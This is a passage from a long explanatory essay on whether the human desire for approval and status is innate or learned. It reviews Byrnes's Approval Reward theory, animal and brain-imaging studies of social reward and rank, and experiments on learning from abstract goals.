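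Byrnes's solution is that learning also happens inside the circuits that produce the reward. The predictors in those circuits respond to the thought of the friend much as they would to her presence. The steering subsystem follows their output and issues a real reward, though a weaker one, so the thought keeps some of its value. Byrnes compares this to the fear of a spider in the room, which doesn't go away when you close your eyes.

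Approval from strangers online is harder to explain. Eli Tyre, in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, pointed out that people seek prestige on internet forums where they never see one another's faces. Byrnes replied that Approval Reward has to begin with people meeting in person, and then spreads to situations with a similar meaning. Friendly replies bring to mind people who are pleased with what you wrote, and the predictors respond to that idea.

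He suspects that people also produce this reward for themselves, perhaps thousands of times a day, by briefly imagining how they look to others. When someone important to him compliments one of his blog posts, he feels an urge to reread it. He thinks this is because he half-imagines the other person enjoying each paragraph.

### The wish to be feared

People can gain rank without being liked. Henrich and Gil-White distinguished two routes to status: prestige, which rests on skill or expertise, and dominance, which rests on intimidation. Cheng et al. (2010) build on this distinction, and *Dominance in Humans*, by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, reviews evidence that the two routes are separate.

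Byrnes proposes that Approval Reward leads people to seek prestige, while a "drive to feel feared" leads some of them to seek dominance. The second drive would use the same parts as the first. A predictor trained on your own fear or submission would detect the same feeling in someone else, arousal would set the size of the reward, and the effect would be strongest when the other person is looking at you. This drive would benefit an animal because, when its rivals submit, it gets food and mates without having to fight for them.

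As drawn, this circuit would produce reward when it shouldn't. If a bully were threatening you and your friend, and your friend gave in, you would enjoy it. Byrnes suggests that the circuit might switch off when you are afraid yourself.

In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes argues that people want to be in charge because they want to feel liked or feared and learn that leading brings this about, not because they have an inborn drive to lead. *The psychological foundations and socioecological variability of human social status* includes the support of allies as a third route to status, alongside dominance and prestige. Neither the drive to feel liked nor the drive to feel feared corresponds directly to this route.

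### Where the theory is weakest

The friend-or-enemy setting is the most speculative part of the circuit. Byrnes imagines two groups of neurons, probably in the hypothalamus, that inhibit each other, as the cells for hunger and fullness do. As far as he knows, nobody has found them. He is also vague about what changes the setting. He suggests that a person might become a friend when thoughts of them coincide with good things, such as being given food when hungry. In the discussion of *Social drives 1*, he says the setting can also flip as attention moves from one side of a person to another, even within a single sentence about Genghis Khan.

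Some evidence from rats is compatible with such a setting. In one experiment, rats freed a trapped companion only if they were on friendly terms with it. But Byrnes points out that a happy squeak might be innately rewarding to a rat, in which case the rat wouldn't need to simulate its companion's feelings.

The shift of attention is hard to check for a different reason. Byrnes warns that people rarely notice attentional gaps lasting a fraction of a second, so failing to notice one is no evidence against his account, and feeling that the account rings true isn't much evidence for it. To test it, someone would have to measure the shift in the brain.

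One reader questioned whether Approval Reward can explain how people came to enforce norms, the shared rules about how to behave. It can explain why people follow a norm such as honesty, since those who value honesty will approve of an honest person. It is less clear why anyone would start to punish dishonesty. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. No one could have learned this in a group where nobody had ever punished anyone, so Approval Reward could keep the practice going but not start it.

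Byrnes replied with a two-step account. Suppose Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth's lobbying makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice's brain moves Beth towards "enemy" and Alice gets angry with her. Everyone sees many quarrels like this and learns that people get angry with those who do things they dislike. After that, someone can impress an admirer of honesty by getting angry with a liar. The reader found this plausible, provided Byrnes could explain how the friend-or-enemy setting changes. Byrnes had already said he hadn't worked that out in detail, so his answer depends on the least certain part of the theory.

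Byrnes still called *Neuroscience of human social instincts* a sketch when he revised it in May 2026, and he describes its specific social circuits as speculative and oversimplified at best. In June 2026 he added a note to an earlier post, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, advising people not to read it because so little of it seemed worth keeping. For example, the post had claimed that a fan of a skateboarding star would come to value skateboarding, because value spreads from the star to whatever the star does. He now thinks the brain would soon learn the difference between watching the star skateboard, which is rewarding, and skateboarding oneself, which may not be. He did not withdraw the claim that wanting approval has an inborn basis, and a month earlier he had written that he was more confident of it than ever.

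### Did evolution aim people at status?

Tyre's post presented status as a counterexample to the idea that genes can make people want only things close to raw sensation, such as sweetness. That idea is a common explanation for why, as people often say, evolution failed to make humans want what it selected for, which is to pass on their genes. People happily use contraception, for example. The markers of status range from money to technical skill to military success, yet people recognise them and carry out plans lasting decades to get them. Tyre thinks male sexual preferences, by contrast, amount to a list of bodily features, so that learning that a woman is infertile does not make her less attractive. He could not write such a list for status. If he is right, evolution managed to connect planning to an abstract, learned concept, which Turner's argument about the genome would rule out.

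Tyre raised the main objection himself in a footnote, that "status" might simply be our name for whichever ancestral social motives still work in modern life. Another participant went further, arguing that if humans had different genes and pursued something else, we would call that status. This participant had learned that grooming is a mark of status among some primates, but felt no urge to be groomed. Tyre later called his post badly written but kept a narrower claim, that genes can instill wants for things that are not close to sensation.

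In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight suggests that whether the objection applies depends on whether anyone would have picked the goal in advance. It is reasonable to credit evolution with making people avoid starvation, which always mattered for having children, but silly to credit it with making them watch short videos, a goal nobody would have predicted. Status passes this test, because being respected plausibly helped our ancestors to reproduce. Dynomight also scores seven goals by how strongly modern people still pursue them, and status gets the highest score, 10 out of 10, though dynomight admits the scores are made up. This makes status a fair example to argue about, but it doesn't show that people who pursue status are pursuing one thing.

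Byrnes doubts that a single learned concept explains the different ways people seek prestige. He imagines Bob, who wants to sit with the popular children at lunch and, at dinner, dreams of being a film star. The steering subsystem could mark both ideas as attractive without Bob having any concept that connects them. Tyre replied that people seek prestige in so many forms that a single learned concept seems the more likely explanation.

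Byrnes's theory can explain much of what impressed Tyre. In his account, the genome can attach reward to other people's approval because "I am happy" and "you are happy" share a concept, and inborn circuits can use a person's own happiness to train predictors on that concept. This would not work for genetic fitness. His theory also allows for approval without status. Byrnes mentions that people might become addicted to artificial friends that flatter them. Such flattery would give someone the feeling of approval without raising their standing among other people, so a person who really wanted status should find it unsatisfying.

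### The case that regard is learned

Perhaps people need no inborn reward for being well regarded, because they learn early that good things happen when others like them. Byrnes calls this alternative "convergent learning". If everyone has similar learning machinery and similar experiences, everyone may end up with the same desire.

The earlier models make it quite plausible that being well regarded could become rewarding. From birth, a baby gets milk, warmth and comfort from people who are smiling at it, so TD learning would soon make smiles valuable. Approval also leads to many different rewards, including food, safety, help and company, so by Skinner's reasoning about money, it should appeal even to someone who has just eaten. It rarely stops bringing these rewards for long, so its value has little chance to fade.

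This account explains several of Byrnes's own examples. A boss's approval is worth more than a neighbour's because a boss can do more for you. A 9-year-old values his parents' approval more than a 4-year-old's admiration because he depends on his parents.

Byrnes gives several reasons for rejecting the view that the desire for approval is learned. Children seek approval reliably and from very early on, people differ in how much they care about it, and they find it hard to stop caring even when nothing else depends on it. None of these reasons is decisive. Babies start learning from faces at once, similar upbringings could make a learned desire reliable, and people could differ because they learn at different speeds. The learned value of approval would also persist for a while when approval brings nothing else, just as the rats in Parkinson's experiment kept working for a cue after the sugar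 had become repulsive.

He next turns to sociopaths, some of whom he thinks get by socially on learned strategy alone. They are known for playing on other people's pity, which is an effective way to get favours. He suggests that most people avoid this because being pitied is the opposite of being admired and therefore feels bad. If everyone had learned to seek admiration only for what it brings, more people should be willing to trade it for favours. This is suggestive, but it rests on his impression of a small and unusual group, who may differ from others in how they learn as well as in what they find rewarding.

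He also argues from credit assignment. In his view, people want something either because it regularly comes within about a second of an innate reward, or because they are consciously thinking of what it will lead to. People who enjoy a compliment aren't usually thinking about its long-term benefits, so he concludes that the compliment must trigger an innate reward. Someone who accepts TD learning can reply that a cue with learned value can reinforce behaviour by itself. The two sides then disagree about how long such a cue keeps reinforcing behaviour after the rewards it predicts stop. The rewards that follow approval almost never stop completely.

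There is also an evolutionary argument for an inborn reward. People who cannot feel pain are often careless about injuries, though they know the damage will matter later. Byrnes thinks being liked is similar, because people who had to work out its benefits each time would often not bother. In Singh and colleagues' simulations, a penalty for thirst was likewise unnecessary in principle but made learning faster. Evolution could therefore have favored an inborn reward for approval, though not necessarily one as elaborate as Byrnes proposes.

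A simpler possibility is that smiles and warm voices are innately rewarding and learning supplies the rest. *Defining Social Reward*, a review of human and animal studies, counts both smiles and compliments as social rewards, but of the two, a brainstem could plausibly detect only smiles without learning. This explanation needs no shift of attention and no friend-or-enemy neurons, but it makes it harder to explain why a rival's warm smile feels bad after they beat you to a promotion. The smile should be pleasant in itself, so learning would have to add enough bitterness to outweigh it, whereas in Byrnes's circuit the rival's pleasure counts as bad from the start.

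## What experiments show about social reward and rank

Adults would behave in much the same way whether they were born wanting to be well regarded or learned to want it. By the time someone is old enough to lie in a brain scanner, approval has been bringing them food, help and company for some twenty years. Three observations would separate the two possibilities:

- **An early response.** Approval rewards a young child or animal before it has had a chance to learn what approval brings.
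- **Persistence.** Approval keeps its appeal for a long time where it never leads to anything else, while a learned cue loses its appeal under the same conditions.
- **Selective loss.** Damage to a small group of cells removes the wish for approval but leaves other wants, and learning in general, intact.

Few experiments on social reward set out to look for any of these, though some come close.

### Working for company

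In *VTA dopamine neuron activity encodes social interaction and promotes reinforcement learning*, Solié, Girard and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in mice meeting an unfamiliar mouse of the same sex. Activity rose in 53 percent of the neurons when both animals took an active part in the contact, in 42 percent when only the recorded mouse did, and in 7 percent when only the other mouse did. The last figure counts slightly against the idea that attention from others is rewarding in itself, though being sniffed by a stranger is very different from being admired.

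The mice then learned to press a lever that opened a door to another mouse. Early in training, 38 percent of the neurons responded during the meeting and 18 percent at the lever press. Later, 17 percent responded during the meeting and 33 percent at the press. When a press unexpectedly gave no access to the other mouse, firing dropped from about two to six seconds later, when the mouse would have expected company. Solié and colleagues call this signal a social prediction error. Dopamine neurons in Schultz's monkeys showed much the same pattern with juice.

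They also tested whether learning depends on this signal by silencing the neurons with light whenever a mouse reached the door after a press. Over 15 days the comparison mice pressed more and more. On average the mice with silenced neurons did not, and 70 percent of them pressed less. They spent as much time near the closed door as the comparison mice, so the silencing had not simply made the place unpleasant.

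*Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* reports that body contact with another rat also activated dopamine neurons and released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Rats that had previously had company showed a weaker dopamine response when they went looking for cocaine. *Superior Colliculus to VTA pathway controls orienting response and influences social interaction* identifies one input to these dopamine neurons in mice, from the superior colliculus, where Byrnes places many of his inborn detectors.

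Dopamine recordings are a poor measure of how much an animal wants company. In *Characterization of nucleus accumbens dopamine dynamics during positive and negative operant reinforcement*, Chow, Pilz and colleagues (2026) trained eleven rats to press one lever for 15 seconds of contact with a familiar rat through a perforated divider, another for a food pellet, and a third to avoid or escape a mild shock. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose when the lever for company or food appeared, and fell at the warning of a shock.

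The same laboratory had already found that rats strongly prefer these pellets to company and will work harder for them. In sessions that offered only one of the three outcomes, the food lever produced a larger dopamine response than the company lever. The rats also pressed it sooner, after a median of 0.9 seconds against 6 seconds for company. When a session mixed all three, the food and company levers produced about the same response. The signal reliably distinguished good outcomes from bad ones, but it did not reliably show which of two good outcomes was better. The mixed sessions always came last, which may have affected the results. Most earlier studies found that cues for a shock raise dopamine, perhaps because they used stronger shocks and offered the animals nothing else.

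All these animals were adults. A laboratory mouse or rat grows up in a litter, where it gets warmth and milk from other animals, so it could have learned to value company the way Wolfe's chimpanzees learned to value poker chips.

### A need for company

Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, looked for cells in the hypothalamus that respond to a lack of company as other cells there respond to a lack of food. They separated adult sister mice for up to five days and measured how long the mice interacted when reunited. Mice that had been apart longer interacted for longer, and an hour together was enough to satisfy a need that had built up over five days. The need for company therefore behaves rather like the bodily needs in Keramati and Gutkin's formula. Some of the six strains of mice reacted much more strongly than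 others, which suggests that the strength of the need is partly inherited.

The researchers then recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus. They found one group of neurons that was active while a mouse was alone and fell silent when it had company, and another group that did the opposite. They used light to switch each group on:

| Neurons stimulated | Effect on social behaviour | Choice of chamber |
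| --- | --- | --- |
| Active when alone | Mice that already had company sought more contact | Avoided the chamber where stimulation occurred |
| Active on reunion | Isolated mice interacted less when reunited | Preferred the chamber where stimulation occurred |

Most of the reunion neurons are inhibitory, and they connect directly to the isolation neurons. They also connect to the region that contains the dopamine neurons, and dopamine rose in the nucleus accumbens when the mice met again. Byrnes imagines a similar arrangement of two opposed groups of cells for his friend-or-enemy setting. But the isolation and reunion neurons respond to whether another mouse is present and do not distinguish friends from enemies.

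The mice judged whether they had company mainly by touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider for three days were as eager for contact afterwards as mice that had been entirely alone. Blind mice behaved like sighted ones. When Liu and colleagues destroyed some of the nerve cells that carry social touch, the mice's need for contact weakened. Isolated mice also wanted less contact after running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, but a bare tunnel made no difference. The cloth reduced activity in more than 90 percent of the isolation neurons. It seems to ease the need for company without providing any, roughly as saccharin tastes sweet without providing calories.

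This is good evidence for an inborn social reward with a crude trigger, because touch reaches the hypothalamus by a route that the genome can specify. Learning is not completely ruled out, since every mouse was once fed by a soft mother and could have learned to link softness with food. But in the psychologist Harry Harlow's experiments, which inspired the tunnels, infant monkeys separated from their mothers clung to a cloth-covered dummy rather than a wire one, even when only the wire one gave milk. This suggests that comfort from touch did not depend on food. However, a cloth tunnel can satisfy this need for contact, so it is different from a need to be well thought of.

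*Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* shows how hard it is to look for selective loss. The study identified cells in the same part of the hypothalamus that became active when female mice met another female after three days alone. Silencing these cells temporarily made the mice investigate, call to and mount the other female less, but killing them reduced only the mounting. Other cells may take over after a permanent loss, in which case a search for cells behind the wish for approval could fail even though the wish is inborn. Failing to find such cells would therefore be only weak evidence against an inborn wish, though finding them would be strong evidence for one.

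### Praise and money in the same people

Experiments on social reward in people rarely involve meeting another person. *Defining Social Reward*, which covers 384 studies, found that they rely heavily on pictures, whereas animal experiments mostly use real encounters. Researchers disagree about which social rewards are inborn. Some think that babies learn very early to value the people who meet their needs, while others think that humans are biologically predisposed to prefer touch and happy faces.

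The best-known experiment on praise is Keise Izuma and colleagues' *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (2008), in which 19 people received money and then praise in a brain scanner. Wake and Izuma describe the procedure in *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards*. In the money session, participants repeatedly chose one of three cards and won 0, 30 or 60 yen. They then answered personality questionnaires and introduced themselves to a video camera, believing that strangers would judge them. In the praise session, they saw their own photograph with words that supposedly described the impression they had made, but which the researchers had chosen beforehand. They also saw judgements of other people, to check whether pleasant words were rewarding regardless of whom they described.

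Praise activated areas of the striatum that overlapped with those activated by money. Since separate groups of neurons could be responding within the same areas, Wake and Izuma later compared the fine pattern of activity there. The patterns for high praise and high winnings were slightly similar in the left caudate nucleus, a part of the striatum, with an average correlation of 0.07, but not reliably similar in the neighbouring left putamen. A program trained to tell high winnings from none could also tell high praise from none with 60 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

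Wake and Izuma suggest that the same neurons process social and monetary rewards. Their brain scans make this somewhat more likely but are too coarse to confirm it. They also found that high praise for oneself produced a pattern of brain activity resembling that for faint praise of someone else, and they tentatively connected this with schadenfreude. The finding would fit Byrnes's theory, in which one circuit produces both schadenfreude and the pleasure of being praised, but it came from an exploratory search through many comparisons.

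These findings don't show where the value of praise comes from, just as the overlap between responses to food and money doesn't show how money got its value.

Differences between people are also hard to interpret. According to the review *The role of the striatum in social behavior*, a good reputation increases activity in the striatum of most people but not of people with autism. This is not clear evidence of selective loss, because autism is not damage to a small group of cells, and people who spend less time attending to faces would also have less opportunity to learn what approval brings. *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self* found that people whose nucleus accumbens responded more to gains in their own reputation than to gains in other people's used social media more. They may use it more because they find approval rewarding, or years of use may have taught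 them to find it rewarding.

Izuma's participants responded to the opinions of strangers who could do little for them, but a single session is too short to show whether that response would persist without any benefit, since learned value also lasts for a while. A better test would give people praise every day for months from a source that could never help them, alongside a token that had once bought things and no longer did. If the token lost its appeal and the praise did not, that would count against the learned account. Even that result would not be conclusive, because praise would still bring benefits in the rest of their lives, and some of that value might spread to the praise in the laboratory.

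### Rank in the scanner

People react to their relative position even when it costs them no money. In *Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum*, pairs of people lay in adjacent scanners and earned money for correct answers in an estimation task. The response in each person's ventral striatum depended partly on what the other received.

Caroline Zink and colleagues at the US National Institute of Mental Health studied rank more directly. According to NIH's *Brain Responds to Changes in Social Standing* (2008), 72 volunteers played a computer game while seeing photographs of a three-star player and a one-star player, supposedly playing in another room. The researchers had invented both players and rigged the results. They told the volunteers to ignore the rankings and said the game was not a competition with the other players.

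The volunteers did not manage to ignore the other players. A picture of the better player activated an area near the front of the brain much more than a picture of the worse one. In a later round, the volunteers' own rank could change. Doing better than the three-star player activated regions that plan actions, and losing to the one-star player activated regions associated with emotional pain and frustration. Volunteers who enjoyed high rank most also responded most strongly in these regions when their rank was threatened. Bownds (2008) quotes the paper's abstract, which describes changes in rank as about as salient to the brain as money.

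Zink's experiment shows that a learned symbol of rank can produce a fast and apparently involuntary reaction. Zink concluded that the processing of rank "seems to be hard-wired" because it occurred without open competition, but this does not follow, since involuntary reactions can also be learned. Adults cannot help reading a word in front of them, though nobody is born able to read. The volunteers had to interpret stars on a screen, and the genome cannot contain anything about those. An inborn concern for rank could explain the reaction, but so could a lifetime in which higher rank brought rewards.

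### Learning one's place

Before people can care about a rank, they have to work out who holds it. Kumaran, Banino and colleagues (2016), in *Computations Underlying Social Hierarchy Learning*, asked 28 people to learn the order of power in two invented nine-person companies. One company included the participant and the other a close friend. Participants saw two people of neighbouring rank, guessed who had more power, and learned whether they were right. They then judged pairs they had never seen together, without being told the answer.

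The Rescorla–Wagner rule fails at this task. Suppose Ann outranks Bob, Bob outranks Cal, and Cal outranks Dee, and the learner sees only neighbours. Bob and Cal each win half of their comparisons, so the rule gives both a value of 0.5 and cannot tell them apart. Chess ratings deal with this problem by taking the opponent into account:

$$\text{winner's gain} = K\,(1 - p)$$

Here *p* is the winner's chance of winning, based on the ratings before the game, *K* sets the size of the changes, and the loser loses as many points as the winner gains. If *K* is 32, beating an equal earns 16 points, while a favourite with a 90 percent chance earns only 3.2. As Ann's lead grows, Bob loses fewer points each time she beats him, but he still takes plenty from Cal, so his rating gradually moves above Cal's.

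Kumaran and colleagues compared a learner of this kind with one that uses Bayesian inference. Their Bayesian model keeps many estimates of the power of all nine people at once, and gives more weight to those that fit each new result. A result about Ann and Bob can therefore change its estimate of Dee's power. The estimates drift slightly over time to imitate forgetting, because participants needed about 200 trials to become good at the task.

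The Bayesian model predicted choices better for 22 of the 28 participants in their own company and for 23 in their friend's. Its advantage came almost entirely from the first half of the experiment, when people were still uncertain, and was greatest for those who learned best. The model also predicted reaction times and confidence better. This suggests that people keep something closer to a map of the hierarchy than a separate score for each colleague. Such a map would explain how one piece of news, such as a rival's promotion, can change a person's sense of where they stand among everyone else.

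People learned the ranks in their friend's company about as well as those in their own, but activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, tracked new information selectively for their own. Activity in the amygdala and hippocampus reflected people's rank even when the task did not require participants to consider it. In an earlier experiment, described in *The Emergence and Representation of Knowledge about Social and Nonsocial Hierarchies*, Kumaran, Melo and Duzel (2012) found that amygdala activity tracked learning about a social hierarchy but not a nonsocial one. The stronger the amygdala's signal for rank, the more rank influenced participants' investment decisions.

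These results are compatible with Turner's argument that no inborn circuit detects a belief such as "she outranks me", because a region can respond to rank in everyone without the genome having connected it to the concept. Byrnes's short-term predictors, some of which he places in the amygdala, would produce the same result through learning. The experiments also did not measure whether participants wanted to rank higher. Participants earned money for knowing the order, and someone can know the order without caring about their own place in it.

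### What earns rank, and how early it matters

If people everywhere admired the same things, the standards for admiration might be inborn. Buss, Durkee and colleagues collected judgements about status from 2,751 people in 14 countries, including Brazil, Eritrea, Japan and Poland, for *Human Status Criteria*. They describe their results as the first systematic record of criteria that may be universal and of criteria that differ for men and women. They expected health, trustworthiness, a willingness to share and supportive relatives to matter to the status of both sexes, reasoning that these made a person valuable to others throughout human evolution.

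Buss and colleagues suggest that people may have separate evolved mechanisms for judging whether someone would make a good ally, relative or partner, just as they have separate tastes for sugar, fat and salt. According to the related sociometer hypothesis, self-esteem is an internal estimate of how much other people should value us.

Agreement between countries is weak evidence that these standards are inborn, because healthy, generous and reliable neighbours are useful everywhere, so people in different countries could learn the same standards separately. The survey also asked what makes others respect a person, and the answers do not show why anyone enjoys being respected.

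Evidence suggests that prestige and dominance are separate routes to rank. Zeng and colleagues report that both bring influence and attention, but people approach and willingly defer to those with prestige, while they fear and avoid those who dominate. Dominance also predicts influence and reproductive success independently of prestige. Some researchers argue that coercion hardly matters for human status, and many hunter-gatherer groups do punish domineering members, first with criticism and ridicule and in extreme cases with death. The two routes can also merge, since an admired leader can use loyal followers to threaten people.

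Two routes to rank would fit Byrnes's proposal of one drive to feel liked and another to feel feared, but they would also fit a learned account, in which people discover that friends help them and frightened rivals back down. The gestures that go with rank are more useful evidence, because a posture, unlike a job title, could serve as a cue for an inborn circuit. Zeng and colleagues describe a human display of pride that resembles the bluff display of chimpanzees, and a display of shame that shares a lowered, crouching posture with the submissive gestures of other primates.

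Theorists use the Hawk–Dove game to explain why natural selection can favor a convention about who gives way. In one version, two animals meet over food worth 4 points, and the loser of a fight loses 10 points. If both fight, each gets (4 − 10)/2 = −3 on average. If both share, each gets 2. If one fights and the other backs down, they get 4 and 0. A population settles at 40 percent fighters, where both strategies average 1.2. If every animal instead fights when it arrived first and backs down otherwise, each gets 4 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages 2, and none are hurt. An animal that always fought would average only 0.5 in such a group.

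Even an arbitrary sign, such as age or time spent in the group, can therefore determine which animal yields. Animals that rely on such signs need to learn which ones matter. The review *Neural systems that facilitate the representation of social rank* makes a similar point about many species in which animals establish their rank through encounters rather than inheriting it.

According to Zeng and colleagues, infants between 6 and 10 months old expect the larger or stronger of two individuals to get what both want. Before their first birthday, they also seem to understand that if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. Zeng and colleagues think these abilities probably have a genetic basis shared with other primates. However, babies of that age have already had months to learn, and knowing who will win is different from wanting to win. A more informative experiment would test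 whether very young infants work harder for a smile or a lowered head directed at them than for one directed at someone else.

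## Goals that gain value through thought, instruction or imitation

People often want things that have never brought them any reward. In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) give the example of someone who decides to become a doctor because they expect a good salary or have seen others do the same. Goals also change how people feel about results. A runner who finishes a marathon in four hours will be pleased if they aimed for four and a half, but disappointed if they aimed for three.

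Planning can explain the appeal of the salary, since the person only has to know what the job leads to. Molinaro and Collins make the stronger claim that adopting a goal can immediately turn an outcome into a reward. They count such outcomes as a third class of reward, alongside innate rewards and things that gain value through pairing with innate rewards.

### Learning from an image labelled "goal"

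Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, tested this claim on students at the University of California, Berkeley. Participants learned by trial and error which of three keys was correct for each picture. Each block used six pictures, shown 12 times each. In some blocks, a correct answer produced "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In the others, each answer produced one of two abstract, fractal-like images. Before every picture, the screen showed both images, labelled "Goal" and "Nongoal", and the correct key always produced the goal image. Participants also pressed a separate key to "collect" each point or goal image, which showed whether they had recognised it.

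In one version, the two images were new on every trial, so no image could have gained value from earlier experience. According to Molinaro and Collins's 2025 preprint of the same paper, the 90 participants still chose the correct key 67 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. With points, they chose correctly 80 percent of the time. The researchers first reported this experiment in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*.

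In this account, the person holds the goal in working memory and compares each outcome with it. A match counts as a reward of 1 and a mismatch as 0. The Rescorla–Wagner rule then adjusts the learned value of pressing a particular key for a particular picture. This value starts at 1/3 because there are three keys. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first correct press raises it to 0.53 and the second to 0.67. With a rate of 0.2, it rises only to 0.47 and then 0.57. The model that best fitted the students' choices had a separate learning rate for each type of block, which suggests that goal images slowed the updating of values and did not simply make people choose more carelessly.

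### Why simple goals teach better

The 2026 paper's first experiment, with 54 participants, varied the number of image pairs in a block from one to four. With one pair, the goal never changed within a block, but participants still did 0.41 standard deviations worse than with points. Their accuracy fell steadily as the number of pairs rose, even though only one pair mattered on any trial. They collected goal images as accurately with four pairs as with one. Molinaro and Collins think people tried to keep all the goals in mind, which left less working memory for learning the keys. But participants might also have confused the images with one another.

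The second experiment addressed this with 51 participants. The feedback images were now eight simple figures that differed in shape, colour and filling. In some blocks a single feature identified the goals, such as being filled. In other blocks no simple rule identified them, and participants had to consider all three features together. Each figure appeared equally often in both kinds of block. Participants learned the keys better when the goals followed a simple rule. The difference was 0.54 standard deviations, or somewhere between 3 and 13 percentage points of accuracy.

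Molinaro and Collins call the explanation reward function compression, which means keeping only the information needed to recognise success. They compare this to a chess player who starts by memorising particular winning positions and later replaces them with a rule such as "control the centre". With practice, the rule moves into long-term memory and no longer takes up working memory. The average time to collect goal figures did fall during the experiment, from 422 to 316 milliseconds, and it fell more when there was a simple rule.

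Four further experiments tested other explanations. With points, participants were correct about 80 percent of the time in the three that reported a figure.

| Goal images | People | Correct answers with goal images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New pair on every trial | 90 | 67% |
| Same pair for the whole experiment | 93 | 77% |
| Same pair on 25, 50 or 75% of trials, new pairs on the rest | 51 | 64%, 61% and 66% |
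| Same pair, with the two labels swapped half the time | 51 | 55%, against 62% with consistent labels |

More repetition made no clear difference in the third experiment, though it should have helped if an image simply gained value each time it accompanied success. Swapping the labels did harm, which would not be expected if people attached value to the labelled image afresh on every trial, without effort or any memory of earlier trials.

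The evidence for compression is still indirect. Participants recognised the goal figures less accurately when no simple rule applied. Their learning was still worse after the researchers adjusted for collecting errors, but participants may have been unsure even when they pressed correctly. People who collected goals faster also learned better, but perhaps they were faster because they already expected to be right. Molinaro and Collins don't specify what algorithm the brain would use to find the rule, and they have no formal model of how the rule reaches long-term memory. Their participants were also all undergraduates pursuing goals that someone else had set.

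If compression works similarly outside the laboratory, it would favour money and rank over vaguer ambitions, because checking whether a salary has risen since last year takes one comparison, while judging whether a career is worthwhile takes many. Molinaro and Collins connect their results with value capture, a philosophical term for people's tendency to adopt a simple measure in place of the richer values it is meant to represent. However, their experiments show only that people learn more easily from simple goals, because participants had no chance to swap a complicated goal for a simpler one.

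### Is meeting a goal rewarding?

Brain scans give some support to the idea that meeting a goal acts as a reward. *When 0 is good* (Pan, Molinaro and Collins, 2025) describes a 2022 study by McDougle and colleagues in which people who pursued abstract goals engaged the brain's reward circuits as they learned. It also cites a 2019 study by Frömer and colleagues in which brain regions associated with value responded strongly to outcomes that fitted the person's goal, even when those outcomes conflicted with what the person found rewarding.

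Their own experiment went further, by making "+0" the goal. The 90 participants had to learn the keys for either two or six pictures:

| Pictures to learn | "+1" as the goal | "+0" as the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 90% correct | 83% correct |
| Six | 75% correct | 71% correct |

People can therefore learn from an outcome that normally means failure, though not quite as well. But Pan and colleagues' analysis casts doubt on whether goals produce reward in such tasks. The model that fitted best combined working memory with a habit-like process that strengthens whichever key the person has just pressed, whatever the result. A model with reward learning in place of the habit-like process fitted worse and, in particular, could not explain why people learning six pictures kept repeating their mistakes.

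If that is right, participants may have used the goal image as information, as a student might mark an answer correct without feeling any pleasure. They may have used points the same way, since the habit model also fit better when "+1" was the goal. Molinaro and Collins accept that their own learning rule probably reflects working memory as well as reward.

The evidence that people came to like the goal images is slightly better. In the experiment that used the same pair of images throughout, participants rated both on a five-point scale. They began with almost no preference (0.05 points) and ended up preferring the goal image by 0.65 points. But by then that image had accompanied success many times, so ordinary learning could explain the change.

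### Where a new goal gets its pull

A twenty-year-old student has spent years being praised for doing what teachers ask. If value attaches to features, as it does in many TD models, the student may already assign a high value to the feature "this is what I was asked to get". Any new image labelled "Goal" would then inherit that value the first time it appears, much as a foreign banknote inherits value from a familiar one. Because the label already predicts success, the blocking effect would also help explain why repeating an image made so little difference.

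On this view, a goal attaches an existing value to a new object. Something similar must be true of goals that people set for themselves, because they have to choose one goal over another. In a 2023 review, Molinaro and Collins treat this choice as an ordinary value-based decision, in which people estimate value from experience, planning or what others do. They acknowledge that the theory can become circular, since goals determine value and value determines goals.

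The review also mentions an extension of Keramati and Gutkin's theory of bodily needs in which a goal works as a "cognitive setpoint". A savings target could then make money rewarding, because each deposit would bring the saver closer to it. If so, people should stop once they reach their target. Hsee's participants nearly did so when they had first said how many jokes they wanted. But the rich households in Carroll's surveys went on saving, so to fit this account they would have had to keep raising their targets.

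### Wanting what other people want

In imitative incentive learning, as Rigoli defines it, a person infers someone else's goal and comes to want it too, without seeing it paired with any reward. In a simpler kind of social learning, conditioned reinforcement by observation, the learner does see the pairing. In a 1976 study by Arenson, for example, children who saw a cue come before other children's rewards later worked for the cue themselves.

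Several experiments seem to show imitative incentive learning, but Rigoli finds another explanation for most of them:

| What people did | What changed | Other explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read about someone who was trying to earn money | They pursued money more | Only people who already cared about money changed, so the story may just have reminded them of it |
| Chose between smaller, sooner and larger, later rewards for someone else, with feedback on each choice | Their own preferences moved towards the other person's | The feedback may have worked as approval |
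| Watched someone choose between two cues that could pay money | They favoured the cue the other person chose | They may have inferred that it paid better |

The best evidence comes from a 2008 study by Greer and Singer-Dudek of children aged three to five. At first, getting a plastic disc after each correct answer did not improve the children's performance. They then watched other children receive discs while working on a task, although they could not see what those children were doing. Afterwards, getting discs did improve their performance. The children could not exchange the discs for anything, so Rigoli concludes that they had come to want them for their own sake.

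The children might also have wanted to be like the others or to avoid being left out. Rigoli discusses a theory that people imitate in order to bond. For example, a child may take up a friend's new game for the sake of the friendship. He counters that children in Albert Bandura's well-known experiment copied an adult's attacks on a doll even in a later setting without obvious social rewards. This would not persuade Byrnes, because the Approval Reward he proposes can arise from merely imagining other people.

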